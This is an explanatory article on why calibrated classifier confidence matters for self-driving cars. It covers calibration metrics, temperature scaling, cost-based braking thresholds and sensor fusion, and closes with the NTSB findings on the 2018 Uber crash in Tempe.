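# Why calibrated confidence matters for classifiers in self-driving cars and on new sensors

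## What it means for a classifier's confidence to be calibrated

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a camera image, to one of several classes. In self-driving cars, classifiers sort what the sensors detect into classes such as pedestrian, cyclist, vehicle and road sign. They are typically neural networks, programs with a very large number of internal settings that developers fit to labelled examples. With each answer, the network outputs a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that represents the probability that the answer is right.

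Other parts of a self-driving car use the classifier's confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car whose network cannot confidently tell whether an obstruction lies ahead. Such a car should rely more on its other sensors to decide whether to brake. This rule works only if the network's confidence is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the network is right. For example, 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence should be right. "Calibration" also refers to the adjustment that produces this match.

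### From an image to a confidence

For each image the network computes one raw score per class, which researchers call a logit. A raw score can be any number, positive or negative, and only the differences between the scores matter. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides the result by the total over all classes:

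pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the raw score of class k and pₖ is its probability. The classifier picks the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence.

If an image has raw scores of 4 for pedestrian, 2 for cyclist and 1 for signpost, the exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the classifier predicts "pedestrian" with confidence 0.84.

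Softmax turns any three numbers into three positive fractions that add up to 1, but it doesn't ensure that a confidence of 0.84 matches the classifier's success rate. To find out whether the classifier correctly classifies 84% of the images with that confidence, developers have to check many of its answers against labels.

### Calibration and accuracy

The formal condition for calibration is

P(answer is right | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

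The vertical bar means "given that". The condition covers only the winning class. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter condition called full calibration, which requires the probabilities of all the classes to match the observed frequencies. In the example above, that would include the 0.11 for cyclist. Most of the work on vehicles and images uses the weaker condition, and so do the figures below.

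Calibration differs from accuracy, which is the share of answers that are right. Suppose two classifiers label the same 100 images and each gets 80 right. The first gives every answer a confidence of 0.80, and the second gives every answer 0.95. Only the first is calibrated. The second is overconfident by 0.15, because a confidence of 0.95 implies 5 errors in 100 and it makes 20. A car that treats 0.95 as safe enough to act on will act on four times as many mistakes as its designers planned for.

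A classifier can be calibrated but useless. If one image in ten shows a pedestrian, a program that answers "no pedestrian" every time with confidence 0.90 is perfectly calibrated but never finds a pedestrian. Berta and colleagues point out that always predicting the class frequencies is the easiest way to calibrate any classifier, but destroys its ability to tell classes apart. They therefore rank calibration methods by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probabilities and the actual outcomes, which penalises both poor calibration and failure to distinguish classes.

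### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

To check calibration on real data, researchers group answers into bins by confidence, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and compute the accuracy within each bin. A reliability diagram plots this accuracy (vertical axis) against confidence (horizontal axis). *Probability calibration*, a page in the manual of the widely used software library scikit-learn, calls this plot a calibration curve. If a classifier is perfectly calibrated, its points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a large gap between a point and the diagonal may come from only a few images.

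The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

For each bin m, accₘ is the accuracy, confₘ is the mean confidence and nₘ is the number of answers; n is the total number of answers. The ECE is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by the number of answers in it.

Suppose a classifier labels 100 images from clear days and 100 from fog, with the clear-day images in one bin and the fog images in another.

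| Images | Share of all images | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 clear-day | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| 100 fog | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| All 200 | 1.0 | 0.875 | 0.75 | | **ECE = 0.125** |

Putting all 200 images in a single bin gives the same ECE, since 0.875 − 0.75 is also 0.125, but this match depends on the numbers in the example. If one group were underconfident and the other overconfident, their gaps would partly cancel in a shared bin and the ECE would be too low. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) notes, citing earlier research, that binning tends to make the ECE understate the true error.

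Studies also choose their bins differently. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, while *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) used 100 bins with equal numbers of images in each. Small differences between ECE figures from different papers therefore mean little. ECE also doesn't show whether a classifier is overconfident or underconfident, because the formula drops the sign of each gap.

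### Temperature scaling

The most popular repair divides every raw score by one positive number, the temperature T, before the softmax step:

pₖ = exp(zₖ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

A temperature above 1 shrinks the differences between the scores and lowers the confidence, while a temperature below 1 raises it. With two classes, the confidence at temperature T is 1 / (1 + exp(−gap / T)), where the gap is the difference between their scores. A gap of 4 gives a confidence of 0.98 at temperature 1 and 0.88 at temperature 2. In the three-class example above, a temperature of 2 lowers the confidence in "pedestrian" from 0.84 to 0.63.

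Dividing all the scores by the same positive number keeps them in the same order, and softmax preserves that order, so the predicted class and the accuracy do not change. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that no other linear adjustment of the scores always leaves the predicted class unchanged.

To fit the temperature T, developers need labelled images that they did not use for training. They run the trained network on these images once, record the raw scores, and find the T that gives the lowest average negative log-likelihood. For each image, the negative log-likelihood is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. It is 0.11 when that probability is 0.90 and 4.6 when it is 0.01, so confident mistakes raise the average a lot. Because T is a single number, the search takes a fraction of a second.

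Temperature scaling can still go wrong on a small calibration set, because the network may make no mistakes on it. Mattei and Loureiro show that the best-fitting temperature is then zero, which pushes every confidence to 1 and makes overconfidence worse.

Guo and colleagues also tried matrix scaling, a more elaborate adjustment that recombines all the scores using a full table of fitted weights. It overfitted badly on data with 100 or more classes. But Berta and colleagues ran nearly 2,000 experiments and found that a matrix method beats temperature scaling if its penalties suit the number of classes and images.

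### Overconfidence in 2017 and since

Guo and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention. They compared LeNet, an older 5-layer network, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Its ECE was 0.165, compared with 0.049 for LeNet. Temperature scaling reduced the ResNet's ECE to 0.013. On most of their image and text datasets, ECE was between 0.04 and 0.10 before recalibration.

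Guo and colleagues attribute overconfidence to training, which minimises the negative log-likelihood. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can lower the negative log-likelihood further only by raising its confidence. That extra confidence is not justified on new images. In one of their training runs, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the test likelihood got worse, so the network became more accurate but its probabilities became less reliable. Deeper and wider networks tended to be worse calibrated, though Guo and colleagues did not claim to have proved the cause.

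The finding holds for the networks of its time, but not for all later ones. Four years later, Minderer and colleagues examined 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found that several of the newer families were both highly accurate and well calibrated. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found that a group of still newer networks is underconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, but had an ECE of 0.094. The Vision Transformer, an older and less accurate network, had an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016, so its underconfidence was easy to correct on familiar data.

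*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested five models that answer questions about images in words, all small enough to be candidates for use in a car. On questions about clean images of street scenes from several cameras, Google's Gemma4-E4B was right 38% of the time and had an ECE of 0.547. Underconfidence alone cannot produce an ECE larger than the accuracy, so overconfidence must account for much of that gap. Nvidia's driving model Alpamayo-1.5 did better, with 50% accuracy and an ECE of 0.191. That ECE is still worse than that of the ResNet of 2017, though Alpamayo's task was much harder.

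Whether large language models are overconfident or underconfident depends heavily on how hard the questions are. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to state their confidence on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time, but most were underconfident on the easy sets. Michael and colleagues think the most likely reason is that harder tasks lower accuracy more than they lower confidence. Not every model follows this pattern. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four types of question.

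In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra forecast its probability of solving open conjectures in geometry. On the 87 conjectures that counted, its mean forecast was 0.617, but it solved only 9, a rate of 0.103. When a solved conjecture was paired with an unsolved one, the solved one had the higher forecast about 71% of the time. Confidence can therefore rank answers fairly well by how likely they are to be correct, even when it is a very poor estimate of that likelihood.

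### Calibration holds relative to a distribution of data

The probability in the definition of calibration is an average over a data distribution, which describes how often each kind of image and label occurs. A classifier is therefore calibrated only for a particular distribution, such as clear days in one city or a certain mixture of weather.

A domain is a set of data gathered under one kind of condition. Clear days are one domain and fog is another; a different city or sensor also makes a new domain. Suppose a developer has labelled images from clear days in Phoenix, rain in Seattle and dusk in Los Angeles. All three are source domains, because labelled data from them is available before the car goes into service. The developer trains the classifier on the Phoenix images alone and uses the Seattle and Los Angeles images to fit the temperature, which makes those two the calibration domains.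 If the car is then used in snow in Minneapolis, that is the target domain. Gong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence Calibration for Domain Generalization under Covariate Shift*, study the case where nobody has any data from the target domain, labelled or not, until the car arrives there.

A classifier can be perfectly calibrated on average across several domains and still be miscalibrated in every one of them. Suppose a classifier gives every answer a confidence of 0.80 and is right on 95 of 100 clear-day images and 65 of 100 fog images. It is right on 160 of the 200 images, or 80%, so its expected calibration error (ECE) over the full set is zero. But it is overconfident by 0.15 in fog, and a car driving in fog would get 65% accuracy from it.

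Temperature scaling has the same limit, because it applies one number to every image. For the 200 images in the table, we can assume for simplicity that there are two classes and that every image in a group has the same confidence. The clear-day images need no correction, so their best temperature is 1. The fog images need a temperature of about 4.3 to lower their confidence from 0.85 to 0.60. A temperature fitted to both groups together is about 1.7. It lowers the clear-day confidence to 0.79, which is 0.11 too low, and the fog confidence to 0.74, which is 0.14 too high.

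Guo and colleagues state that their results assume the training, calibration and test images all come from the same distribution. Gong and colleagues observe that calibration is usually lost when the distribution changes. This can happen even under covariate shift, where the mix of images changes but the right answer for any given image does not. Temperature scaling can then make calibration worse. When Hekler and colleagues tested the image network EVA on ImageNet photographs with artificial damage such as blur, temperature scaling left its ECE 0.034 higher than no adjustment did at the highest severity.

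## How a vehicle acts on confidence and what a wrong figure costs

When a car's camera detects a shape at the roadside, the car must brake or drive on before it is certain whether the shape is a pedestrian. This decision requires the probability that the shape is a pedestrian as well as the most likely class. A car that used only the most likely class would drive on even if the shape had a 40% chance of being a person. How low that chance must be before driving on is reasonable depends on how bad it would be to hit a pedestrian compared with braking unnecessarily.

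### The braking threshold

A false alarm means braking for nothing, which costs time and comfort and can cause a rear-end collision. A miss means driving on towards a real pedestrian. Let a false alarm cost 1 unit and a miss cost λ units, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. If p is the probability that the shape is a pedestrian, then

expected cost of braking = 1 − p

expected cost of driving on = λ × p

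Braking is at least as cheap when 1 − p ≤ λp, which rearranges to

p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ)

*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) derives this rule for an object detector, which draws boxes around objects in an image and gives each box a class and a confidence. There, λ is the number of false alarms that a developer will accept to avoid one missed object, and the system keeps a box only if its probability reaches the threshold. The rule is older than that paper, and *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits Elkan with the general form, in which the threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the costs of a false alarm and a miss.

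With λ = 1 the threshold is 0.50, and the car acts on the more likely class. With λ = 10 it is 0.091, and with λ = 100 it is about 0.01. As misses become more harmful, the decision depends on smaller probabilities. λ also varies during a drive, because hard braking is more dangerous with a lorry close behind.

The derivation uses the true probability, but the car has only the detector's score. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that if the score is calibrated and is the only information available, applying the same threshold to it as one would to the true probability minimizes expected loss.

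### A wrong figure near the threshold

Suppose λ = 19, so the threshold is 0.05. In fog, the detector gives a shape a 0.02 probability of being a pedestrian, but 20% of the shapes that get this score in fog are pedestrians.

| | Cost of driving on (19 × p) | Cost of braking (1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's figure, p = 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.98 |
| Actual rate in fog, p = 0.20 | 3.80 | 0.80 |

The car drives on because the detector's confidence implies that driving on has less than half the expected loss of braking. The actual expected loss of driving on is almost five times that of braking. Each such decision loses 3.0 units on average, as much as three needless stops.

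With two classes, a score of 0.02 for "pedestrian" means a confidence of 0.98 in "no pedestrian". That answer is right only 80% of the time, so the detector is overconfident by 0.18 despite the low score. A temperature of about 2.8, fitted to fog alone, would raise the score to 0.20.

Overestimating the chance that a shape is a pedestrian does less harm per case than underestimating it. If the detector assigns a confidence of 0.10 to shapes that are pedestrians only 1% of the time, the car brakes at an expected loss of 0.99, when driving on would have had an expected loss of 0.19. The extra loss is 0.80 per case, though the car may meet a great many such cases.

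Some errors don't change what the car does. If a shape has a score of 0.30 but a true rate of 0.60, the car brakes either way. The mistaken score of 0.02 changes the decision only if the threshold lies between 0.02 and 0.20, which means a λ between 4 and 49. Calibration therefore matters most near the thresholds a particular car uses, and the ECE can hide a large error there because it averages over all answers.

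Taylor and colleagues found an error of this kind in real fog. They used labelled frames from the driving dataset BDD100K to fit a model that turns the raw outputs of YOLOv8x, a widely used detector, into probabilities. On other BDD100K frames, the ECE was only 0.11 percentage points. But on DAWN, a collection of traffic photographs taken in bad weather, the model gave some fog boxes a probability near 9.1%, the threshold for λ = 10, and 17% of these were real objects. The expected loss is 1.7 for dropping such a box and 0.83 for keeping it, whereas at a true 9.1% the two would be equal. The system therefore wrongly drops fog boxes just below the threshold.

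Tests with simulated driving give less direct evidence, because their planners act on forecasts of movement rather than on classes. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) tested one planner with two forecasters of where other road users will go. HAICU can use the class probabilities from perception, but Trajectron++ cannot. When planning 8 seconds ahead in the nuPlan simulator, the planner scored 0.79 overall with HAICU and 0.55 with Trajectron++. Shah and colleagues attribute the gap to the better overall fit of HAICU's forecasts. The gap is not evidence for using class probabilities, because nuPlan does not supply any, and both forecasters had an ECE of 0.13 there.

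Their second experiment tests the effect of a wrong figure more directly. They kept HAICU's predicted positions and multiplied only its stated uncertainty. With five times the uncertainty, the overall score fell from 0.73 to 0.64. With a quarter of it, the car covered 70% of the distance that an expert driver did, up from 60%, but the average time to collision fell from 3.19 to 2.27 seconds. The margins of error are wide, but the direction is what one would expect, since a planner that receives too little uncertainty drives closer to other vehicles.

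*Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) reports a similar tradeoff on recorded scenes. Planners reached their goal more often when the forecasts' confidence levels were close to correct, but their routes were somewhat longer. Modest improvements in calibration made no noticeable difference, which fits the threshold argument, since a correction helps only if it changes the action.

### How one overconfident sensor outweighs another

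A car with several sensors has some protection against a wrong figure from one of them. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) gives this protection as a reason for carrying cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and radar, which still works in heavy rain, fog or dust that blinds a camera. The protection depends on how the car combines the figures.

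Chen, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Object Detection via Probabilistic Ensembling*, use Bayes' theorem to derive a rule for combining probabilities from two sensors. For each class, the rule multiplies the two probabilities and divides by how common the class is, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If pedestrians and non-pedestrians are equally common among the candidate shapes, this amounts to multiplying the two sensors' odds, p / (1 − p).

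Suppose the radar gives a probability of 0.90, which is odds of 9, and the camera gives 0.01, which is odds of 1/99. Multiplying the odds gives 0.091, or a combined probability of about 0.08. The radar was right, but the camera's extreme figure outweighed it. If the camera had given 0.30 instead, the product would have been 3.86 and the combined probability about 0.79.

| Camera | Radar | Combined |
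|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.08 |
| 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| no detection | 0.90 | 0.90 |

At λ = 19 the car would still brake at 0.08, but at λ = 9 the threshold is 0.10 and it would drive on. The last row follows because Chen and colleagues leave a detector out of the calculation when it reports nothing for an object. A camera that reports nothing therefore does less harm than one that reports a confident "no".

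The rule assumes that the sensors are independent once the true class is known, so a camera error makes a radar error neither more nor less likely. Bad weather can break this assumption by degrading several sensors at once. If fog lowers two sensors' scores to 0.05 each, the rule treats them as separate pieces of evidence and returns 0.003. Chen and colleagues found that the method helps even where independence fails. In their tests with ordinary and thermal cameras, it beat earlier methods by more than 13% in relative terms. It also beat averaging the two scores, which can lower the total even when the second sensor agrees with the first. For example, scores of 0.80 and 0.70 average to 0.75, while the Bayesian rule gives 0.90.

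Many newer systems merge the sensors' data inside one network, so there are no separate probabilities to multiply, but they have a related problem. *RAF* (2026) describes adding a camera to detectors that already combined lidar and radar. The camera improved results in normal weather, but in bad weather it helped little or even made them worse. The paper proposes weighting camera features by how reliable they are at the time.

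### Declining to answer

So far the car has had to choose between two actions, but it can also decline to decide and slow down, stop or ask a person. In 1970 Chow worked out when a classifier should decline. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1 and declining has a loss of c, then answering with confidence p has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the classifier should answer only if its confidence is above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes, where the classifier answers "yes" if its confidence in "yes" is above 1 − c, answers "no" if that confidence is below c, and declines in between.

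Under this rule, an overconfident classifier can answer when it should decline. If c = 0.10, the classifier should answer only when its confidence is above 0.90. A classifier that always reports 0.95 but is right 80% of the time will answer every time, with an average loss of 0.20, when declining would have limited the loss to 0.10. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Chow assumed known probabilities, and Fumera and colleagues later showed that his rule performs poorly when the estimates contain large errors.

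*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) measures the cost of wrong confidence figures, though for language tasks. A model either acts on a request automatically or passes it to a person for review. A wrong automatic action costs as much as ten reviews, so the model should act only when its confidence is at least 0.90. Reviewing everything would cost 1.00 per item. Laya, a multilingual model, cost 0.99 per item with its original confidence, so its automatic decisions saved almost nothing. Temperature scaling reduced its cost to 0.79. Jev, a better-calibrated model, cost 0.248.

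Suppose the car can also slow down to look again, at a loss of 0.3 units whether or not a pedestrian is there. With λ = 19, driving on then has the lowest expected loss below a probability of about 0.016, braking has the lowest above 0.70, and slowing down has the lowest in between. The car now slows down for the foggy shape mistakenly scored 0.02, for an expected loss of 0.3 instead of the 3.8 from driving on. At a score of 0.01, a slightly larger error, the car would still have driven on.

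Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that autonomous vehicles are generally programmed to stop and ask for remote assistance when they are unsure. A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed a drawback of this policy. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm the choice. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the Saturday of the outage, and that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. Some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion, and Waymo paused the service.

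Waymo does not attribute the requests to any particular confidence figure. The episode still shows that c is not fixed, because declining does more harm when many cars do it at once. Underconfidence can therefore be harmful too. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively.

### What calibration guarantees to a decision maker

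Swap regret is the largest reduction in average loss that a car could have achieved over its past decisions by consistently replacing one action with another, such as braking wherever it drove on. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains that forecasts of a yes-or-no event are calibrated if and only if everyone who acts on them as if they were true probabilities has zero swap regret, whatever loss they assign to each action and outcome.

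One half of this result follows from grouping the cases by forecast. If the forecasts are calibrated, 2% of the shapes with a forecast of 0.02 are pedestrians, so the action with the smallest expected loss at a probability of 0.02 also has the smallest average loss for that group. The same holds for every other group, so no rule that uses only the forecast can do better, even one that remaps the forecasts first. If instead 20% of the shapes in the 0.02 group are pedestrians, treating 0.02 as 0.20 lowers the average loss for every car with a λ between 4 and 49.

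Like calibration, the guarantee holds only for a particular distribution of data. It also assumes that the decision maker knows only the forecast. A car that can also detect fog may do better by treating the same score differently in fog. The guarantee can hold even when the forecasts are uninformative. If a detector gave every shape a score equal to the overall share of pedestrians, say 0.10, the car with λ = 19 would brake every time and have no swap regret.

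The ECE also limits the average loss that miscalibration can cause. Bairaktari and colleagues use the fact that swap regret is at most twice the ECE when the best and worst outcomes differ by 1 unit. In the braking example they differ by 19 units, so the limit is 38 times the ECE. An ECE of 0.01, which would count as excellent in most studies, still allows an average swap regret of up to 0.38 units per decision.

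The guarantee is hard to check on real data. In a finite sample, almost every forecast is a slightly different number, so with hindsight one could match each number to whichever action turned out to be right. Bairaktari and colleagues give an example in which perfectly calibrated forecasts show an apparent regret of at least 1/9, however large the sample. Their solution is for the decision maker to round the forecasts before acting on them, so that each rounded value covers many cases.

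A single decision maker whose loss function is known doesn't need full calibration. According to *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* (2024), it is enough for the forecasts to be right on average across the cases that lead to each action. For the car with λ = 19, the average forecast among the shapes it brakes for has to match the share of pedestrians among them, and likewise for the shapes it ignores.

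### Tuning the threshold without calibrated probabilities

Developers of one car with one λ may not need probabilities at all. They can try many thresholds on labelled data and keep the one with the lowest total cost, which *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* calls thresholding. In the fog example, tuning on fog images could lower the threshold to 0.02, and the car would then brake correctly, even though 0.02 would still be wrong as a probability. Tuning uses only the order of the scores. Similarly, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out that Chow's rule with a fixed cost of declining requires knowing only which side of the threshold a case falls on.

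This objection is correct for one condition and one cost ratio. A change in the ratio is also manageable as long as the labelled data remains representative. Taylor and colleagues compute the best threshold for every λ from one set of labelled frames and store the results as a list of 258 switching points.

A confidence threshold set in one condition may not hold in another. Taylor and colleagues set a threshold on clear days so that the detector would miss at most 20% of objects, but at night it missed 28% to 36%. A separate threshold for each kind of weather can bring misses back within the limit, provided the car can identify the weather.

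When costs are very unequal, a tuned threshold depends on a handful of mistakes in the tuning data. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* tests a case where an error costs as much as 100 reviews. On new data, one model's cost per item was 0.90 with the tuned threshold and 0.59 with the threshold from the formula. Temperature scaling does not always help at such extremes. For another version of the model, it raised the cost of using the formula's threshold from 0.83 to 1.01, though the difference comes from accepting 5 errors rather than 1 among 1,000 items.

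Like tuned thresholds, calibrated probabilities go wrong when the weather changes, as the fog boxes with 17% real objects showed. Their advantage is that a developer can reuse them. *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (2024) notes that they let the user set the costs of errors after training, and *Classifier Calibration* (2021) adds that a simple formula can adjust them when class frequencies change. For example, if both kinds of error cost the same, a classifier trained on equal numbers of pedestrians and non-pedestrians needs a threshold of 0.25 instead of 0.50 in a place where pedestrians outnumber other shapes three to one. Sensor fusion also needs probabilities, because a tuned threshold reduces each sensor's output to a yes or a no, which can't be multiplied as odds.

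### Cars trained end to end

The argument so far applies to cars in which one program classifies objects and another chooses the action. Many newer systems are trained end to end, with a single network that learns to turn sensor data into a path for the car. In the purest form, such a network never outputs a class or a confidence, so there would be nothing to calibrate.

Commercial systems seldom take this pure form. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that learns end to end but still outputs objects and their attributes alongside its internal signals, partly so that a separate onboard layer can check each proposed path. In its 2026 post, Waymo argues that a network that goes straight from pixels to steering is too hard to understand, and calls the checking layer non-negotiable. Waymo does not explain in either post how that layer treats an object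 whose class is uncertain.

Other developers also keep conventional parts. Nvidia pairs an end-to-end driver with a parallel classical safety system in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. According to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also lists a "policy and safety evaluator" among the components of the company's driving system. One of the two driving modes in *openpilot 0.10*, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, still uses a classical rule for following the car in front. The release notes also mention a model output called lead probability, which concerns that car. By contrast, Nvidia describes its model Alpamayo 2 Super as producing a path and a written explanation of the decision. The explanation can help engineers trace a failure, but it is not a probability that a planner could compare with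 a threshold.

Where an end-to-end system does lack a usable measure of doubt, researchers have started to add one. Ryu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SUPER-AD*, call current end-to-end planners "uncertainty-blind" and report that their calibration errors are high. Their own system draws a map of the road from above and estimates, for each pixel, the probability p that the car can drive there. It then computes a safety score

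S = p × (1 − H) + 0.5 × H

where H measures doubt, from 0 when p is 0 or 1 up to 1 when p is 0.5. A pixel with p = 0.90 gets a score of about 0.71. Each candidate path takes the score of its worst pixel, and the planner favours paths with high scores.

On a set of difficult and safety-critical scenes, the system scored 66.6 out of 100 with the map but without the uncertainty, and 69.2 with both. The complete system reached 69.7, while a rival that used lidar as well as cameras scored 66.2. Over the full test set, which consists mostly of easier scenes, the complete system led the same rival by only 0.3 points. The safety score still depends on the p that goes into it. It tempers moderate confidence but does little about extreme overconfidence, so a pixel with a mistaken p of 0.99 still gets a safety score of 0.95.

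In *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Wintel, Høeg and colleagues (2025) estimate uncertainty from planned paths instead of class probabilities. Their network generates 128 possible paths for each moment, and a wide spread among them indicates high uncertainty. A simple safety rule based on this spread raised the driving score in simulation by 1.7%. The rule depends on the spread matching reality, just as a classifier-based rule depends on the probability of a pedestrian. If fog made all 128 paths agree on a wrong course, the rule would not detect the error.

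## Two US investigations of crashes involving failed perception

The losses described so far come from worked examples, simulations and recorded scenes. Two US agencies have investigated crashes on public roads in which a car's software misidentified what was ahead or did not detect that its cameras' view was impaired. Neither agency is known to have published the software's confidence scores, so both cases need cautious interpretation.

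### The Tempe crash of 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental driving software, with an employee behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents but does not assign blame.

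The crash happened on a dry road lit by street lights, on a route Uber's test cars had driven about 50,000 times. The software reported no sensor failures.

The software combined data from one lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, and sorted objects into vehicles, bicycles, pedestrians and "other". It predicted each object's path from the object's earlier positions and a goal typical of its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, would normally continue along that lane. An "other" object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the software ignored the object's earlier positions.

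| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later rows) | Stationary, not in the car's way |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's way |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
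| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's way |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its way |

The woman was walking across the road, but the software never predicted that she would cross. When it classified her as a vehicle, or as a bicycle, twice in a row, it had enough history to predict her path, but the path it predicted was along the lane. The next change of class then erased the history that could have shown her moving sideways. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer to the right of her, as if she would stay where she was, but by 1.2 seconds it could no longer do so.

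### The one-second delay

Uber's software limited braking to a deceleration of 7 m/s² and a jerk (the rate of change of deceleration) of 5 m/s³. If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the software treated the situation as an emergency and delayed braking for one second. During that second, it checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. Uber told the NTSB that it added the delay because false alarms could cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres, so it accepted a greater risk from misses to reduce false alarms.

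The operator got no alert when the delay began. If the danger remained after one second, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if that could still prevent the collision. If it couldn't, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually.

In Tempe, the delay lasted from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact. The car was travelling at 43 mph when the delay began and hit the woman at 39 mph. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that braking immediately, within Uber's braking limits, would have reduced the impact speed only to between 30 and 35 mph.

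Recognising the danger earlier would have helped much more. At 44.6 mph, a car braking within both limits needs about 42 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 2.1 seconds without braking. If the software had predicted the woman's path 2.6 seconds before impact, when it first classified her as a bicycle, the car could have stopped in time without exceeding either limit.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes and to account for people crossing outside crosswalks. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new version classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. Uber also removed the one-second delay and reported no increase in false alarms, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

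### What the Tempe crash reveals about confidence

The NTSB's table of data from the car includes classes, predicted paths and speeds, but no confidence scores. The changes of class suggest that the classifier had trouble telling the classes apart, but they do not show whether its confidence was too high. If the probabilities for "vehicle" and "other" were 0.41 and 0.40, a slight change in the data could reverse their order, and a confidence of 0.41 might have been about right. If the classifier instead gave each class 0.95 in turn, it was overconfident about this object.

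Even a full set of confidence scores from this crash could not show whether the classifier was calibrated. That would take many separate cases, and these scores would be repeated readings of the same woman over a few seconds.

The NTSB's description shows that the software made little use of any doubt about the class. It predicted a path from whichever class the object had at that moment, and nothing in the description suggests that a class with a probability of 0.41 led to a more cautious path than one with 0.95. A planner that allowed for several classes at once, or just tracked the object's movement, could have slowed down earlier. Better calibration would not have helped a planner that ignored the probabilities, and temperature scaling would not have changed the classes.

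The software's treatment of jaywalkers is the fault that most resembles a wrong probability. According to the NTSB, the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design did not allow for jaywalking. In effect, it treated the chance of meeting a pedestrian there as close to zero. Yet Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered jaywalkers. The NTSB does not attribute this design fault to a wrong confidence estimate by the classifier. Even classifying her correctly might not have been enough, because the software could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

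The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, not the software's perception, as the probable cause of the crash. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

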